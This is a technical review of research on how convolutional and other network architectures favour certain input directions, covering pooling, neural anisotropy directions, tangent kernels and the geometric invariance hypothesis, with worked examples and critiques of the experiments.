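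- a signal part proportional to ε²m²[ℓ], present only at frequency ℓ;
- a noise part proportional to σ²m²[t], present at every frequency t.

Curvature matters because it limits the learning rate. Gradient descent overshoots and diverges if its steps are too large for the most sharply curved direction, so the same learning rate makes slow progress where the loss is nearly flat. The researchers therefore compare the signal's curvature with the largest curvature due to noise:

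ζ(ℓ) = ε²m²[ℓ] / (σ² max m²).

The network learns the signal quickly even with a small learning rate when ζ is much larger than 1, but learning is slow when ζ is around 1 or below.

With pairwise averaging and σ = 0.5, as in the speed test, ζ is 3.4 at D/8, 2 at D/4 and 0.59 at 3D/8. At σ = 3, ζ never exceeds 0.11, so the network learns the signal slowly at every frequency. The signal's curvature is still almost six times smaller at 3D/8 than at D/8.

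In this simplified model, a weak response only delays learning, but in a deep network the delay could also lead to the wrong solution. While the network slowly learns the signal, it can reduce the loss by memorising noise at frequencies where its response is strong. Once it fits the training labels, the gradients that would teach it v shrink, as in *Gradient Starvation*. This would explain why the networks fit the training images but failed on new ones. It also fits the ResNet-18 result, since more training images make the noise harder to memorise. The researchers similarly suggest that when a network can fit its training data in several ways, it ends up with the solution along the directions its architecture favours.

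The curvature formula averages over random weights, so it describes the start of training. The curvature changes as training changes the weights. The formula also doesn't cover memorisation, so the evidence that slow learning leads to poor test accuracy comes from the experiments.

### Does convolution favour particular frequencies by itself?

If pooling causes the uneven results, convolution without pooling should treat frequencies more equally. The clearest theory is about linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. Such a network always computes β·x for some list of weights β, however many layers it has. Its architecture therefore doesn't limit which linear classifiers it can represent, but it does affect which one training finds.

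*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) examines which classifier a linear network approaches as gradient descent drives the loss to zero on separable data. A fully connected network of any depth approaches the classifier with the largest margin. A two-layer convolutional network approaches the weight vector β that minimises the sum of the magnitudes of its Fourier coefficients, Σ|β̂[d]|, while keeping y(β·x) at 1 or more for every training point.

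The difference arises because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients. With filters as wide as the input, each Fourier coefficient of β is the product of one coefficient from the convolution and one from the final layer. For a product of size b, the sum of the two squared factors is smallest when both have size √b, which gives 2b. This minimum grows in proportion to b, whereas the corresponding sum of squares in a classifier trained directly grows with b².

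This favours classifiers that use few frequencies. Consider two of the same length, one with a single coefficient of size 1 and the other with four of size ½. Direct training treats their cost as equal, but in the two-layer convolutional network the second costs twice as much. With a third layer, it costs about 2.5 times as much, because greater depth strengthens the preference for sparsity. (Beyond two layers, the proof guarantees only a stationary point of the cost, which need not be its minimum.)

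The theorem gives every frequency the same penalty, which agrees with the even accuracy across frequencies after the researchers removed pooling. But it also implies a preference that the Fourier-direction test misses. A single pixel is a direction too, and its energy is spread over all 1,024 frequencies. Its coefficients have a size of 1/32 each, which add up to 32, compared with about 1.4 for a cosine wave of the same length. For this kind of network, the penalty for reading the label from one pixel is therefore about 23 times as large as for reading it from one wave. The test uses only waves and cannot detect this difference, so an architecture can have uniform accuracy across frequencies and still favor some directions over others.

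Gunasekar and colleagues point out that practical filters are much narrower than the input, which can change the result. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out the cost for other widths, measured as the smallest total of squared weights that can produce a given classifier. With a filter one value wide, the preference for few frequencies disappears completely, and the cost depends only on the length of β. With a filter two values wide, the cost is proportional to the square root of

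min over α of Σ |β̂[d]|² / (1 + α cos(2πd/D)), with α between −1 and 1.

A positive α gives low frequencies a smaller penalty than high ones, and a negative α does the reverse. The network's weights can adapt to whichever suits the classifier. For a single wave, the formula gives the same penalty at the lowest and highest frequencies, about 0.71 times the penalty at D/4. Narrow filters therefore mildly favour some frequencies, but they do not favour coarse patterns over fine ones.

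The number of filters does not affect this cost when the input has one channel, as in the Fourier-direction test. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the predicted independence in linear networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in ReLU networks trained on MNIST.

Without pooling, the data can still determine which frequencies a convolutional network uses. In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) followed a two-layer linear convolutional network through training. The network learned the differences between the classes' average images in stages, using only the strongest frequencies in each difference. Fully connected linear networks are not restricted in this way. The analysis assumes that images of the same class are almost identical, so it does not apply directly to the Fourier-direction test, where noise dominates every image. But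 it suggests another reason why the margins of convolutional networks followed the content of the images when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues flipped them.

### What pooling gains in return

Pooling makes some directions harder to learn, but it also has a benefit. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, calculated both effects for a kernel method derived from a one-layer convolutional network. Their inputs are rows of d random values, each +1 or −1, and the network processes patches of q neighbouring values.

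They consider targets that are weighted sums of local terms, one for each position in the row. A target's frequency describes how the weights vary with position. It is zero when all the weights are equal and highest when they alternate between plus and minus. When each term is a single input value, the target is an ordinary Fourier wave, like the signal in the Fourier-direction test.

Averaging over ω neighbouring positions multiplies the kernel's strength at frequency j by

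κⱼ = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/ω) cos(2πjk/d),

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, ω − 1. The larger this factor, the fewer examples the method needs. For ω = 2 it becomes 1 + cos(2πj/d), which equals 2cos²(πj/d). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the same squared response that controls the speed of learning in the linear pooling model. Without pooling, ω is 1 and the factor is 1 at every frequency, so convolution alone favours none of them.

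Misiakiewicz and Mei tested the theory on two targets built from products of three neighbouring values, with d = 30 and q = 10. One target gave every position the same sign and the other alternated the signs. Averaging over five positions gives factors of 5 and 0.2, a difference of 25 times. For the target with equal signs, the theory predicts that the number of examples needed is on the order of:

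| Kernel | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 27,000 |
| Convolution, no pooling | 3,000 |
| Convolution, averaging over 5 positions | 600 |
| Convolution, averaging over all positions | 100 |

In the simulations, the errors fell at around these sizes. The fully connected kernel and the convolution without pooling did exactly as well on the alternating target as before. With averaging over five positions, the error was higher than on the equal-sign target, and with averaging over all positions, the alternating target was impossible to learn.

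Pooling therefore greatly reduces the training data needed when small shifts of an image don't change its label, as is usually the case for photographs of objects. In many of the tasks in the Fourier-direction test, small shifts do change the label. For example, shifting the finest checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, which is the pattern of the opposite class.

The kernel results also help to separate the effects of pooling's two steps, averaging values and then discarding some of them. Misiakiewicz and Mei conjectured, and confirmed numerically, that the discarding leaves the low-frequency part of the kernel almost unchanged, as long as the layer keeps at least one value in every ω. The preference for low frequencies in their setting therefore comes from the averaging. In the pooling theorem, however, information is lost because discarding values makes different waves identical.

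Kernel methods can't learn a protective filter like the one in the example above. The analysis is also limited to one layer and to averaging. It doesn't cover max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and is standard in VGG networks. Together with the linear models, the analysis gives a convincing reason why pooling would create a directional bias, but it doesn't predict the four convolutional networks' different patterns of success.

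## Can an architecture's preferred directions be found before training?

The Fourier tests required training a new network for each of 1,024 directions, and there is no reason to think Fourier waves are the best directions to test. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* avoids both problems with a method that needs only untrained networks.

The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture are perpendicular input directions of length 1, one for each input dimension, ranked by how readily the architecture separates data along them. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, measure this by the number of training examples a network needs to learn a label that depends on that direction alone. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, the first NAD is the easiest direction and the 1,024th is the hardest.

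### Separating two points

The method starts from a classification task with just two points: x, labelled +1, and x + v, labelled −1. A network with a single output f separates them well if its outputs at the two points are far apart. The square of that gap is roughly the squared slope of f along v:

q(v) = (f(x) − f(x + v))² ≈ (v·∇f(x))².

Training widens the gap by changing the weights θ, and it does so faster if q responds strongly to them. By the chain rule, the gradient of q with respect to the weights is

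2(v·∇f(x))Mv,

where M is the mixed derivative, a table of how much each weight affects each input slope. Averaged over random initial weights, the length of this gradient is at most

2 × √(average of (v·∇f(x))²) × √(average of ‖Mv‖²).

The first average measures how steep the network already is along v, and the second measures how easily training can change that steepness. If either is very small, training starts slowly along v.

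The first average equals vᵀGv, where G is the input-gradient covariance,

G = average over random weights of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

G resembles the average gradient outer product from the earlier section on noise, but it averages over many untrained networks at one input instead of many training points for one trained network. Movahedi and colleagues later renamed G the "average geometry" and averaged it over inputs as well.

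The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the average squared slope along it. The first eigenvector has the largest average squared slope of any direction, the second has the largest of any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The researchers use these eigenvectors to estimate the NADs.

Ranking directions by M instead gave a very similar result for most of the networks examined. But the entries of M are tiny in a random network, which makes the calculation unstable, and a full table for a large network can have more than a trillion entries.

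### How much the Markov bound proves

The paper supports the ranking with a second argument, which counts networks. If a quantity is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often it can be much larger than its average. Applied to the squared slope, it gives

P((v·∇f(x))² ≥ η) ≤ vᵀGv / η

for any threshold η. If the average squared slope along v is 0.01, for example, then at most 1 per cent of random networks have a squared slope of 1 or more. Networks that separate data along v are rare, so the researchers argue that training will have trouble finding one.

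The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't strictly rank directions. Suppose the slope along direction A is 10 in 1 per cent of random networks and zero in the rest, while the slope along direction B is 1 in half of them and zero in the rest. The average squared slope is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher, even though a squared slope of at least 1 is fifty times as common along B.

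Training moves the weights towards a solution rather than drawing random networks until one fits, so a solution that is rare among random networks may still be easy to reach. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, call a similar argument for image generators a heuristic, and in their setting the easier directions are the ones with the smallest eigenvalues. The main evidence for the NAD ranking is therefore how well it predicts the results of training.

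### The algorithm

To estimate the NADs of an architecture:

1. Choose an input x and a step size h.
2. Draw a network with random weights, using the architecture's standard starting distribution.
3. Raise the first pixel of x by h and record the output, then lower it by h from its original value and record the output again. The difference divided by 2h is the estimated slope for that pixel. Do the same for every other pixel to get the whole gradient.
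4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many new networks.
5. Run a principal component analysis on the collected gradients. This standard method finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on.

The researchers' script for LeNet, *nad_computation.py*, uses 10,000 random networks and one input of Gaussian noise. It computes 2,048 outputs per network, about 20 million in total, but trains none of the networks.

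The computation required rises steeply with image size, as a referee of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* objected. For a standard ImageNet photograph, G would have about 23 billion entries.

### Why such a coarse step?

The researchers used a finite difference with h = 100, although approximating a slope normally requires a very small h. Pixels in the script's random image have a typical size of 1, so each step changes one pixel by a hundred times that. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, would give the exact slopes much faster, but the researchers report that they needed the coarse step to get meaningful results. They suspect that it hides small local fluctuations in the network's output, but leave the question open.

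The behaviour of ReLU units suggests a more specific explanation. A single unit outputs ρ(φx), where φ is a random weight and ρ is the ReLU. At x = 1, its exact slope is φ if φ is positive and zero if φ is negative. With h = 100, the estimated slope is 0.505φ for a positive weight and 0.495φ for a negative one. The coarse step therefore gives about half of φ in both cases, as if the unit were linear, and the result hardly depends on x.

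The paper also works out a version of the linear pooling model with a ReLU, where the same thing happens. At a single input, the exact covariance mixes the waves that pooling merges, and how it mixes them depends on the signs of that input's coefficients. A coarse step removes this dependence and restores the ranking of the linear model.

Later work seems to have removed this cancellation by other means. Movahedi and colleagues average over random inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replace ReLU with GeLU, a smooth substitute, and take derivatives at an all-zero image. GeLU has a slope of ½ at zero, so if the units have no added constants, every unit passes on half its signal. The cancellation is less exact in deep networks than in a single unit, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Computing the NADs of one architecture in all three ways would test it.

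### Architectures with no preferred direction

For a few simple networks, G has an exact formula. In each case below, the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero.

| Network | Average squared slope | Preferred directions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | σ_θ² in every direction | None |
| One hidden layer of n ReLU units | ½nσ_θ²σ_Φ² in every direction | None |
| Linear pooling model | σ_θ²σ_φ²m²[ℓ] for the wave at frequency ℓ | Waves that pass through the averaging step |

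Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the final-layer weights, σ_Φ and σ_φ are those of the earlier weights, and m[ℓ] is the averaging step's response at frequency ℓ.

For logistic regression, f(x) = θ·x, so the gradient with respect to x is θ. At initialization, the components of θ are independent and have equal variance, so the average squared slope is the same in every direction.

In the one-hidden-layer network, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units, each multiplied by its weight in the final layer. Reversing the sign of a unit's weight vector switches the unit on or off at x but leaves its squared slope along v unchanged. Both signs are equally likely, so the ReLU halves the average squared slope in every direction and favours none. (The paper's proof has the input dimension D in place of n, which is correct only when the two are equal.)

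A rotation argument extends this to MLPs of any depth if G also averages over Gaussian inputs. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weight vectors, and rotated Gaussian weights are as likely as the original ones, so no direction can stand out. A convolutional network lacks this symmetry because its filters apply the same weights to small neighbourhoods. After a rotation that mixes distant pixels, generally no choice of filters will give the same outputs as before.

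For the pooling model, the NADs are ordered by m², so the coarsest waves come first when the model averages pairs of values. The average of ‖Mv‖² is also proportional to m², so both parts of the two-point argument give the same ranking. The curvature of the loss also gave this ranking in the previous section.

### Does the ranking predict accuracy?

The researchers repeated the one-feature experiment with the same settings as in the Fourier tests, but set the informative direction v to one NAD after another. The test accuracy of the convolutional networks fell steadily from the early NADs to the late ones, whereas in the Fourier basis it had not always fallen as frequency rose. The NAD ranking came from untrained networks, so it predicted this decline before training.

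Accuracy fell earlier and more sharply in architectures whose eigenvalues shrank faster. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on photographs, had the strongest bias.

The MLP's accuracy did not fall. Its measured eigenvalues declined slightly, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of gradient samples. This is plausible, because random-matrix theory predicts that with 10,000 gradients in 1,024 dimensions, even a network with no preferred directions would have a largest measured eigenvalue nearly four times its smallest. If the researchers are right, the MLP's NADs are an arbitrary set of directions.

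The ranking also predicted training speed. With less noise, LeNet and ResNet-18 reached almost 100 per cent test accuracy on every NAD tested, but took much longer to reach a small loss on the late ones. With the original noise, both needed fewer images to generalise when the signal was on an early NAD than on a late one. A ResNet-18 can still generalise perfectly on a late NAD if it has enough images.

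These differences did not show up in a random basis partly because the average squared slope along a random direction is usually close to the average of all the eigenvalues of G.

### Planting a signal in CIFAR-10

The next experiment tested whether NADs also matter for photographs. The researchers added a faint class-revealing signal to every CIFAR-10 training image, trained a ResNet-18, and tested it on the original test images, which lacked the signal. If the network relied on the signal, it would do badly.

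Each direction can mark two classes, one with a value of +0.05 and the other with −0.05, so ten classes need five directions. Two consecutive NADs in three colour channels provide six. In each image, the researchers replaced the content along the direction for its class with that class's value. According to the paper, this makes the classes linearly separable from the planted signal alone.

Test accuracy was very low when the signal was on the first NADs and rose gradually toward the last ones, where the network classified the test images almost as if the signal were absent. The loss of original content can't explain the low accuracy, because each image lost content in only one of its 3,072 dimensions.

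The researchers suggest that a network first tries to fit its training data with features on the early NADs and adds later ones only as needed. If the signal is on an early NAD, the network can fit the labels before it has learned much about the photographs, whereas it learns the photographs first if the signal is on a late NAD. A network that learns all its features at once, but at different speeds, could produce a similar curve, so the plain-language version of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* goes too far in claiming that only the researchers' account can explain the gradual rise.

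The referee who objected to the cost also pointed out that the experiment shows where a planted signal is easy to learn but doesn't show where the useful features of CIFAR-10 lie. The experiment would probably give the same result with synthetic data instead of photographs. To test a network's dependence on NADs more directly, the referee suggested training it on ordinary CIFAR-10, then changing or deleting an image's components along the top NADs to see whether the prediction changes.

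The experiment uses a method from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training examples to control what a network learns. The paper warns that attackers could use NADs to strengthen backdoors (hidden weaknesses planted during training) or perturbations that fool a trained network, but it does not test such attacks. The results show that the damage from a faint planted signal depends heavily on the signal's direction.

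### Reversing the data along the NADs

The second CIFAR-10 experiment reversed the order of each image's components along the NADs, so that the component along the first NAD moved to the last, and so on. Like frequency flipping, this preserves all the information in the images and the distance between any two of them. The researchers trained several convolutional networks on the original images and on the reversed ones, using the same settings, and tested each network on the kind of images it was trained on.

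The networks fitted nearly all the training images in both versions, but were much less accurate on the reversed test images. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks do well on photographs partly because their NADs line up with the features that generalise. They think the field has gradually arrived at architectures with a suitable bias.

The drop is much larger than the one from frequency flipping, which lowered the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks by at most two points. But part of it may not be due to the architecture's preferred directions. Flipping the frequency grid keeps waves of similar frequency next to each other. The NAD order of a network such as DenseNet-121 does not run evenly from coarse to fine, so reversing it can send similar waves to unrelated frequencies and scatter an edge across the whole image. Convolutional filters rely on nearby pixels being related,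 so they would work poorly on such an image whichever directions the architecture favoured.

A control that shuffled the components at random would help separate the two effects. If alignment with the NADs matters in itself, accuracy should be lower after an exact reversal than after a typical shuffle. The researchers' reply persuaded the referee who had questioned the first experiment to recommend weak acceptance, but the referee remained unconvinced that the performance of current networks depends on NADs.

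### The neural tangent kernel

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a firmer theoretical basis for NADs in the neural tangent kernel. Suppose a network takes a small training step on one example x′. Its output at another input x then changes in proportion to

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θf(x)·∇_θf(x′),

where ∇_θf is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much learning about x′ affects the answer at x.

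If the weights stay close to their initial values, the output is roughly a linear function of them, and the network behaves like a kernel method with Θ as its similarity measure. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that this description is exact for infinitely wide networks and that their Θ stays constant throughout training. For networks of practical size, the description is only an approximation.

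A target g is easier for a kernel method if examples with similar targets reinforce one another. One measure of this is the alignment between g and the kernel, which is the average of g(x)Θ(x, x′)g(x′) over pairs of inputs. For a target that depends on a single direction, g(x) = v·x, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive a simple formula:

1. Because Θ is a product of two gradients, the alignment equals the squared length of the average of (v·x)∇_θf(x).
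2. For standard Gaussian inputs, averaging a function multiplied by v·x gives the function's average slope along v. This result is known as Stein's lemma.
3. The slope of ∇_θf(x) along v is Mv, where M is the mixed derivative from the two-point task. The alignment is therefore ‖M̄v‖², with M̄ the average of M over inputs.

In this theory, the NADs are perpendicular directions, ordered from the one M̄ amplifies most to the one it amplifies least. For logistic regression, M̄ leaves every direction unchanged, so the alignment is always 1 and no direction is easier than another.

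Alignment also sets a minimum distance that the linearised network's weights must move from their starting point to produce the target v·x. This minimum is 1/√alignment, so an alignment of 0.01 means moving at least 10 units. Low alignment is therefore a reliable sign that a target is difficult, but high alignment doesn't guarantee that it is easy, because the weights may have to move farther than the minimum.

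The researchers tested the new ranking on one-feature data with ε = 1 and σ = 1. Convolutional networks again did better on directions with higher alignment. The networks were also much more accurate than their linearised versions, even though the theory behind the ranking describes the linearised versions.

In another test, the networks had to learn artificial labels for CIFAR-10 images. The labels were derived from the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are its counterpart of eigenvectors and can be ordered by difficulty. Real and linearised networks again agreed on which labels were harder, but the linearised ones were much more accurate. The kernel can therefore be used to predict which of two tasks will be harder for a network, but not how well the network will do on either. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy gap to changes in the kernel during training, and acknowledge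 that the theoretical NADs are not guaranteed to match the biases of real networks.

### When either of two signals is enough

A task is underspecified if very different solutions do equally well on the available data. In *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) asked whether NADs determine which solution a network finds.

The experiment used synthetic images with two channels, either of which was enough to classify every image. The first channel had a signal of ±1 along a direction v₁, the second had a signal of ±0.5 along v₂, and both had noise with σ = 1 in all other directions. The linear margin formula shows how much the choice of signal matters. The table gives distances from a class centre.

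| Signal used | Distance to boundary | Margin along v₁ | Margin along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with the largest possible margin | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| v₁ only | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| v₂ only | 0.5 | infinite | 0.5 |

For many pairs of NADs, the researchers trained networks on data with a signal on each NAD, then set one signal to zero at test time to find out which one each network used. When both signals were on early NADs, a ResNet-18 used both and had close to the largest possible margin. When one was on a much later NAD, the network often ignored it completely, even if it was the stronger signal. When both were on late NADs, overall accuracy was worse. LeNet also preferred the signal on the earlier NAD, even when it was weaker.

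An MLP classified all the test images correctly for every pair. Its boundary depended mainly on the stronger signal and hardly changed with the choice of NADs.

Changing the pair of NADs rotates the data within each channel without changing the strength of the signals or the noise. A linear classifier with the largest margin would rotate with the data. The ResNet-18, however, could become nearly invariant to the stronger signal after such a rotation, even if its margin along that signal had been about 1. The architecture therefore affected which of two equally reliable signals the boundary followed.

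In their second experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel with a linear signal that identified the group. A network biased towards simple features should use the linear signal and ignore the photographs.

The MLP always relied on the signal. LeNet and ResNet-18 did so only when the signal was on one of the first few NADs. When it was on a later one, they relied on the photographs, although this required a more complex boundary and gave lower test accuracy. They seemed unable to combine the two sources, and switched abruptly from the signal to the photographs as the NAD index rose. The researchers chose the signal strength and noise to make this switch clear, so the index at which it happened is specific to this experiment.

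In the earlier two-feature experiment, an MLP also used a more complex feature instead of a linear one, but only when the linear feature was very faint. In the convolutional networks, the linear signal kept the same strength and only its direction changed. How simple a feature is for a network therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the number of cuts needed to separate the classes.

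## Do these preferences last through training and carry over to other tasks and models?

NADs come from untrained networks, and most of the tests so far used classes that a flat boundary can separate. Movahedi and colleagues asked whether the same preferences apply to curved boundaries and whether they survive training. They started with the concentric-circles task, with Gaussian noise in every direction outside the plane of the circles. A ResNet-18 rarely learns the circles when they lie in a random plane, but an MLP with one wide enough hidden layer can learn them in any plane.

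To find out why, they compared two planes that share their first axis, a direction to which untrained ResNet-18s are sensitive. In one plane, untrained networks are also sensitive to the second axis, and the trained network learned a circular boundary regardless of the random seed. In the other, untrained networks hardly respond to the second axis. The trained network did not learn the signal along that axis and instead fitted noise in directions to which it did respond.

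One unfavourable axis is enough to reduce accuracy because the circles overlap when projected onto a single axis. With radii of 1 and 2, for example, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate can correctly label at most 83 per cent of points.

Movahedi and colleagues propose the geometric invariance hypothesis to explain this. According to the hypothesis, training can change a network's sensitivity only in certain input directions, which depend on the architecture. Sensitivity in the other directions stays almost the same.

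### How sensitivity starts to change

The hypothesis concerns the input-gradient covariance G, which gives the average squared slope of untrained networks in each direction. Movahedi and colleagues extend G to later times. Gₜ is the same average over networks that have trained for a time t from different starting weights. They call the rate at which it changes Δ. The third quantity is the data covariance,

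S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction. (It is a plain sum, without subtracting the mean.)

They prove two theorems about Δ at the start of training, both for a squared-error loss:

- In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Δ becomes proportional to S as the width and the input dimension grow.
- In a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling, Δ becomes proportional to GSG as the width grows.

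A simpler model shows why G appears on both sides of S. Suppose a fixed stage A, such as averaging, comes before the trainable weights θ, so that f(x) = θ·Ax. The slope of the output with respect to the input is then w = Aᵀθ. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², G is σ²AᵀA. Gradient descent in very small steps changes the slope at the rate

dw/dt = −AᵀA(Sw − b), where b = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

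Averaged over the starting weights, the initial rate of change of wwᵀ is −(2/σ²)GSG. G appears twice because a pattern in the data passes through the fixed stage to reach the weights, and a change in the weights passes back through it to affect the slope. If there is no fixed stage, G is the same in every direction, and only S makes the rate of change differ between directions.

Movahedi and colleagues work through an example with three input values. A filter with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, slides over the input, and the network averages the two results, so the slopes are ½(θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂). The table gives the relative size of G in its three preferred directions, and of GSG when the data vary equally in every direction.

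| Direction | G | GSG |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 9 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Along (1, −1, 1) the slopes cancel for any choice of weights, so no training data can create a boundary there. Between the other two directions, a threefold difference in G becomes a ninefold difference in how fast sensitivity changes. (The paper prints σ²/2 as the factor in front of G, where the calculation gives σ²/4. This doesn't affect the ratios.)

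They also prove that ReLU convolutional networks without pooling layers or skip connections (links that carry a signal past some layers) have no preferred directions, just like MLPs. The proof ignores the edges of the image, where fewer filter positions cover each pixel. Convolutional networks without pooling reached roughly even accuracy across frequencies, which agrees with this result.

### Why the labels do not matter at first

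The labels enter the equation for dw/dt only through b, and that term drops out of the initial average because a starting weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Movahedi and colleagues prove the same for any network with a linear last layer whose starting weights are Gaussian with mean zero, again with squared-error loss.

This seems to contradict the evidence that boundaries end up close along discriminative features, but the theorem covers only the first moment of training. Take a linear classifier with no fixed stage and starting weights of variance 1. One input direction has the value +1 or −1 according to the class, and another contains noise with variance 9. If S and b are averages over the examples, the average squared slopes at time t are

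- informative direction: e^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−t))²
- noise direction: e^(−18t)

| Time t | Informative direction | Noise direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Both slopes fall at first, and the noise slope falls nine times as fast because the noise has nine times the variance. The labels contribute the term (1 − e^(−t))², which starts at zero and at first grows like t². It therefore has no effect on the initial rate, but by the end it accounts for almost all the remaining sensitivity. The theorems therefore describe how networks begin to lose their random initial sensitivity, before they learn sensitivity from the labels.

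### From the theorems to the hypothesis

The two theorems cover very simple networks at the start of training. Movahedi and colleagues extend them with two conjectures. The first is that Δ roughly follows GSG at the start of training in every architecture. The second, the geometric invariance hypothesis, is that changes stay within the leading directions of GSG throughout training. "Invariance" here means that the slope along a direction hardly changes. If the slope along a direction starts small and stays small, the boundary will usually be far away in that direction.

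To test the first conjecture, they divided CIFAR-10 into animals and other objects and trained an MLP, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on 5,000 images of each kind. They estimated Gₜ from 25 trained networks per architecture. For the MLP, S and GSG correlated with Gₜ almost equally, as they should if G favours no direction. For the other three, early in training, GSG matched Gₜ much better than S did. They also saw the predicted pattern with random labels.

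The researchers take a rising correlation between Gₜ and GSG as support for the conjecture. But in both of their theorems the constant of proportionality is negative, and subtracting a little of GSG from G should make the correlation fall at first. The rise probably comes from the growth that follows. In the linear model, that growth is proportional to GbbᵀG, and with random labels bbᵀ averages to S, so the growth is on average proportional to GSG. The experiment supports the idea that the architecture filters what a network learns from the data, but it doesn't confirm the formula for the start of training.

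### Memorising data in favoured and disfavoured directions

To test the second conjecture, they generated Gaussian inputs with covariance G, so that the data varied most in the directions to which the untrained network was most sensitive. They then reversed the order of the eigenvalues, which put most of the variation in the directions to which the network was least sensitive. The labels were random in both cases, so the network could only memorise them.

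G changed far less during training on the reversed data than on the aligned data. The small three-value network suggests why. Its average squared output is proportional to 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 10 on aligned data, but only 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1 on reversed data. The reversed inputs barely affect the output, so the network has little to learn from.

The resistance seems only to slow learning. When the researchers increased the number of examples from 10,000 to as many as 100,000, which also increased the number of training steps, a ResNet-18 became able to fit the reversed data. When they used larger batches to keep the number of steps constant, it again had difficulty. They conclude that long training can move the weights so far from their initial values that the initial G no longer determines what a network can fit.

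### Curved boundaries

The next experiment used CIFAR-10 images with artificial labels that depended on a single direction u. A linear label was the sign of x·u plus a constant, a quadratic one used (x·u)², and a sinusoidal one used the sine of x·u. LeNet, ResNet-18 and ViT were each trained until they fitted all the training labels. Test accuracy fell as u moved from the leading eigenvectors of GSG to the later ones, and it fell sooner for the more complex labels.

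Part of this decline may come from noise in the labels rather than from architecture. Before calculating each image's label, the researchers added noise with 0.2 times the variance of the pixels. According to figures from Melamed and colleagues, the 2,856 weakest directions of CIFAR-10 have on average only about 0.05 times the variance of a pixel, so in such a direction the noise would affect a linear label more than the image does. If the values are roughly Gaussian and the classes equal in size, even a perfect classifier would match only about 65 per cent of the labels, compared with about 96 per cent in a typical strong direction. Directions late in the GSG ranking tend to be weak, so accuracy would fall along the ranking even for a network with no preferences. Testing an MLP would have shown how large this effect is, but the researchers did not include one.

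A second version of the experiment avoids most of this problem by using synthetic data that vary by a similar amount in every direction. On these data, the MLP was about equally accurate whichever direction carried the signal, but the accuracy of LeNet, ResNet-18 and ViT followed the eigenvalues of G for all three kinds of label. This is the best evidence that NADs matter for curved boundaries as well as flat ones, and that vision transformers have them too.

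The preference also persisted under different training settings. A slightly reduced LeNet kept it with 50,000 training examples, about as many as the network had weights. ResNet-18 had it at learning rates from 0.001 to 1, although the smallest rates gave lower accuracy overall. Long training may therefore let a network fit data in disfavoured directions without making it generalise equally well in all directions.

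### A complex feature in a favoured direction

Movahedi and colleagues also tested the architecture's preference against simplicity bias. Their synthetic data had a linear feature along u₁ and a pair of concentric circles in the plane of u₂ and u₃, and either feature alone was enough to determine the class. They kept the circles in favoured directions and moved u₁ from favoured directions to disfavoured ones.

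When u₁ was a favoured direction, the networks relied entirely on the linear feature. They classified perfectly from it alone and were at chance when they had only the circles. As u₁ moved down the ranking, they relied more on the circles, even though a circular boundary is more complex. In the 2021 experiment with photographs and a linear signal, convolutional networks switched abruptly from one to the other. The switch was more gradual here, so its sharpness seems to depend on the task.

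### Can G identify useful images and features?

If a network learns little from disfavoured directions, removing them from the data should have little effect on its accuracy. The researchers found directions in which the animal and object photographs vary a lot but G is small. They removed these directions from the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy fell less than when they removed random directions containing the same amount of variation.

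They also scaled all CIFAR-10 training images to the same length, scored each one by its average squared slope under G, and discarded those with the lowest scores. The table compares this with discarding images at random.

| Network | Images discarded | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 50% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| LeNet | 90% | 45.1% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 50% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
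| ResNet-18 | 90% | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| ViT | 50% | 51.5% | 52.2% |
| ViT | 90% | 35.6% | 36.2% |

The gains are consistent but at most about two points. The score doesn't account for whether the content in favoured directions is informative about the class, so large gains would be surprising.

### How much of the initial preference survives?

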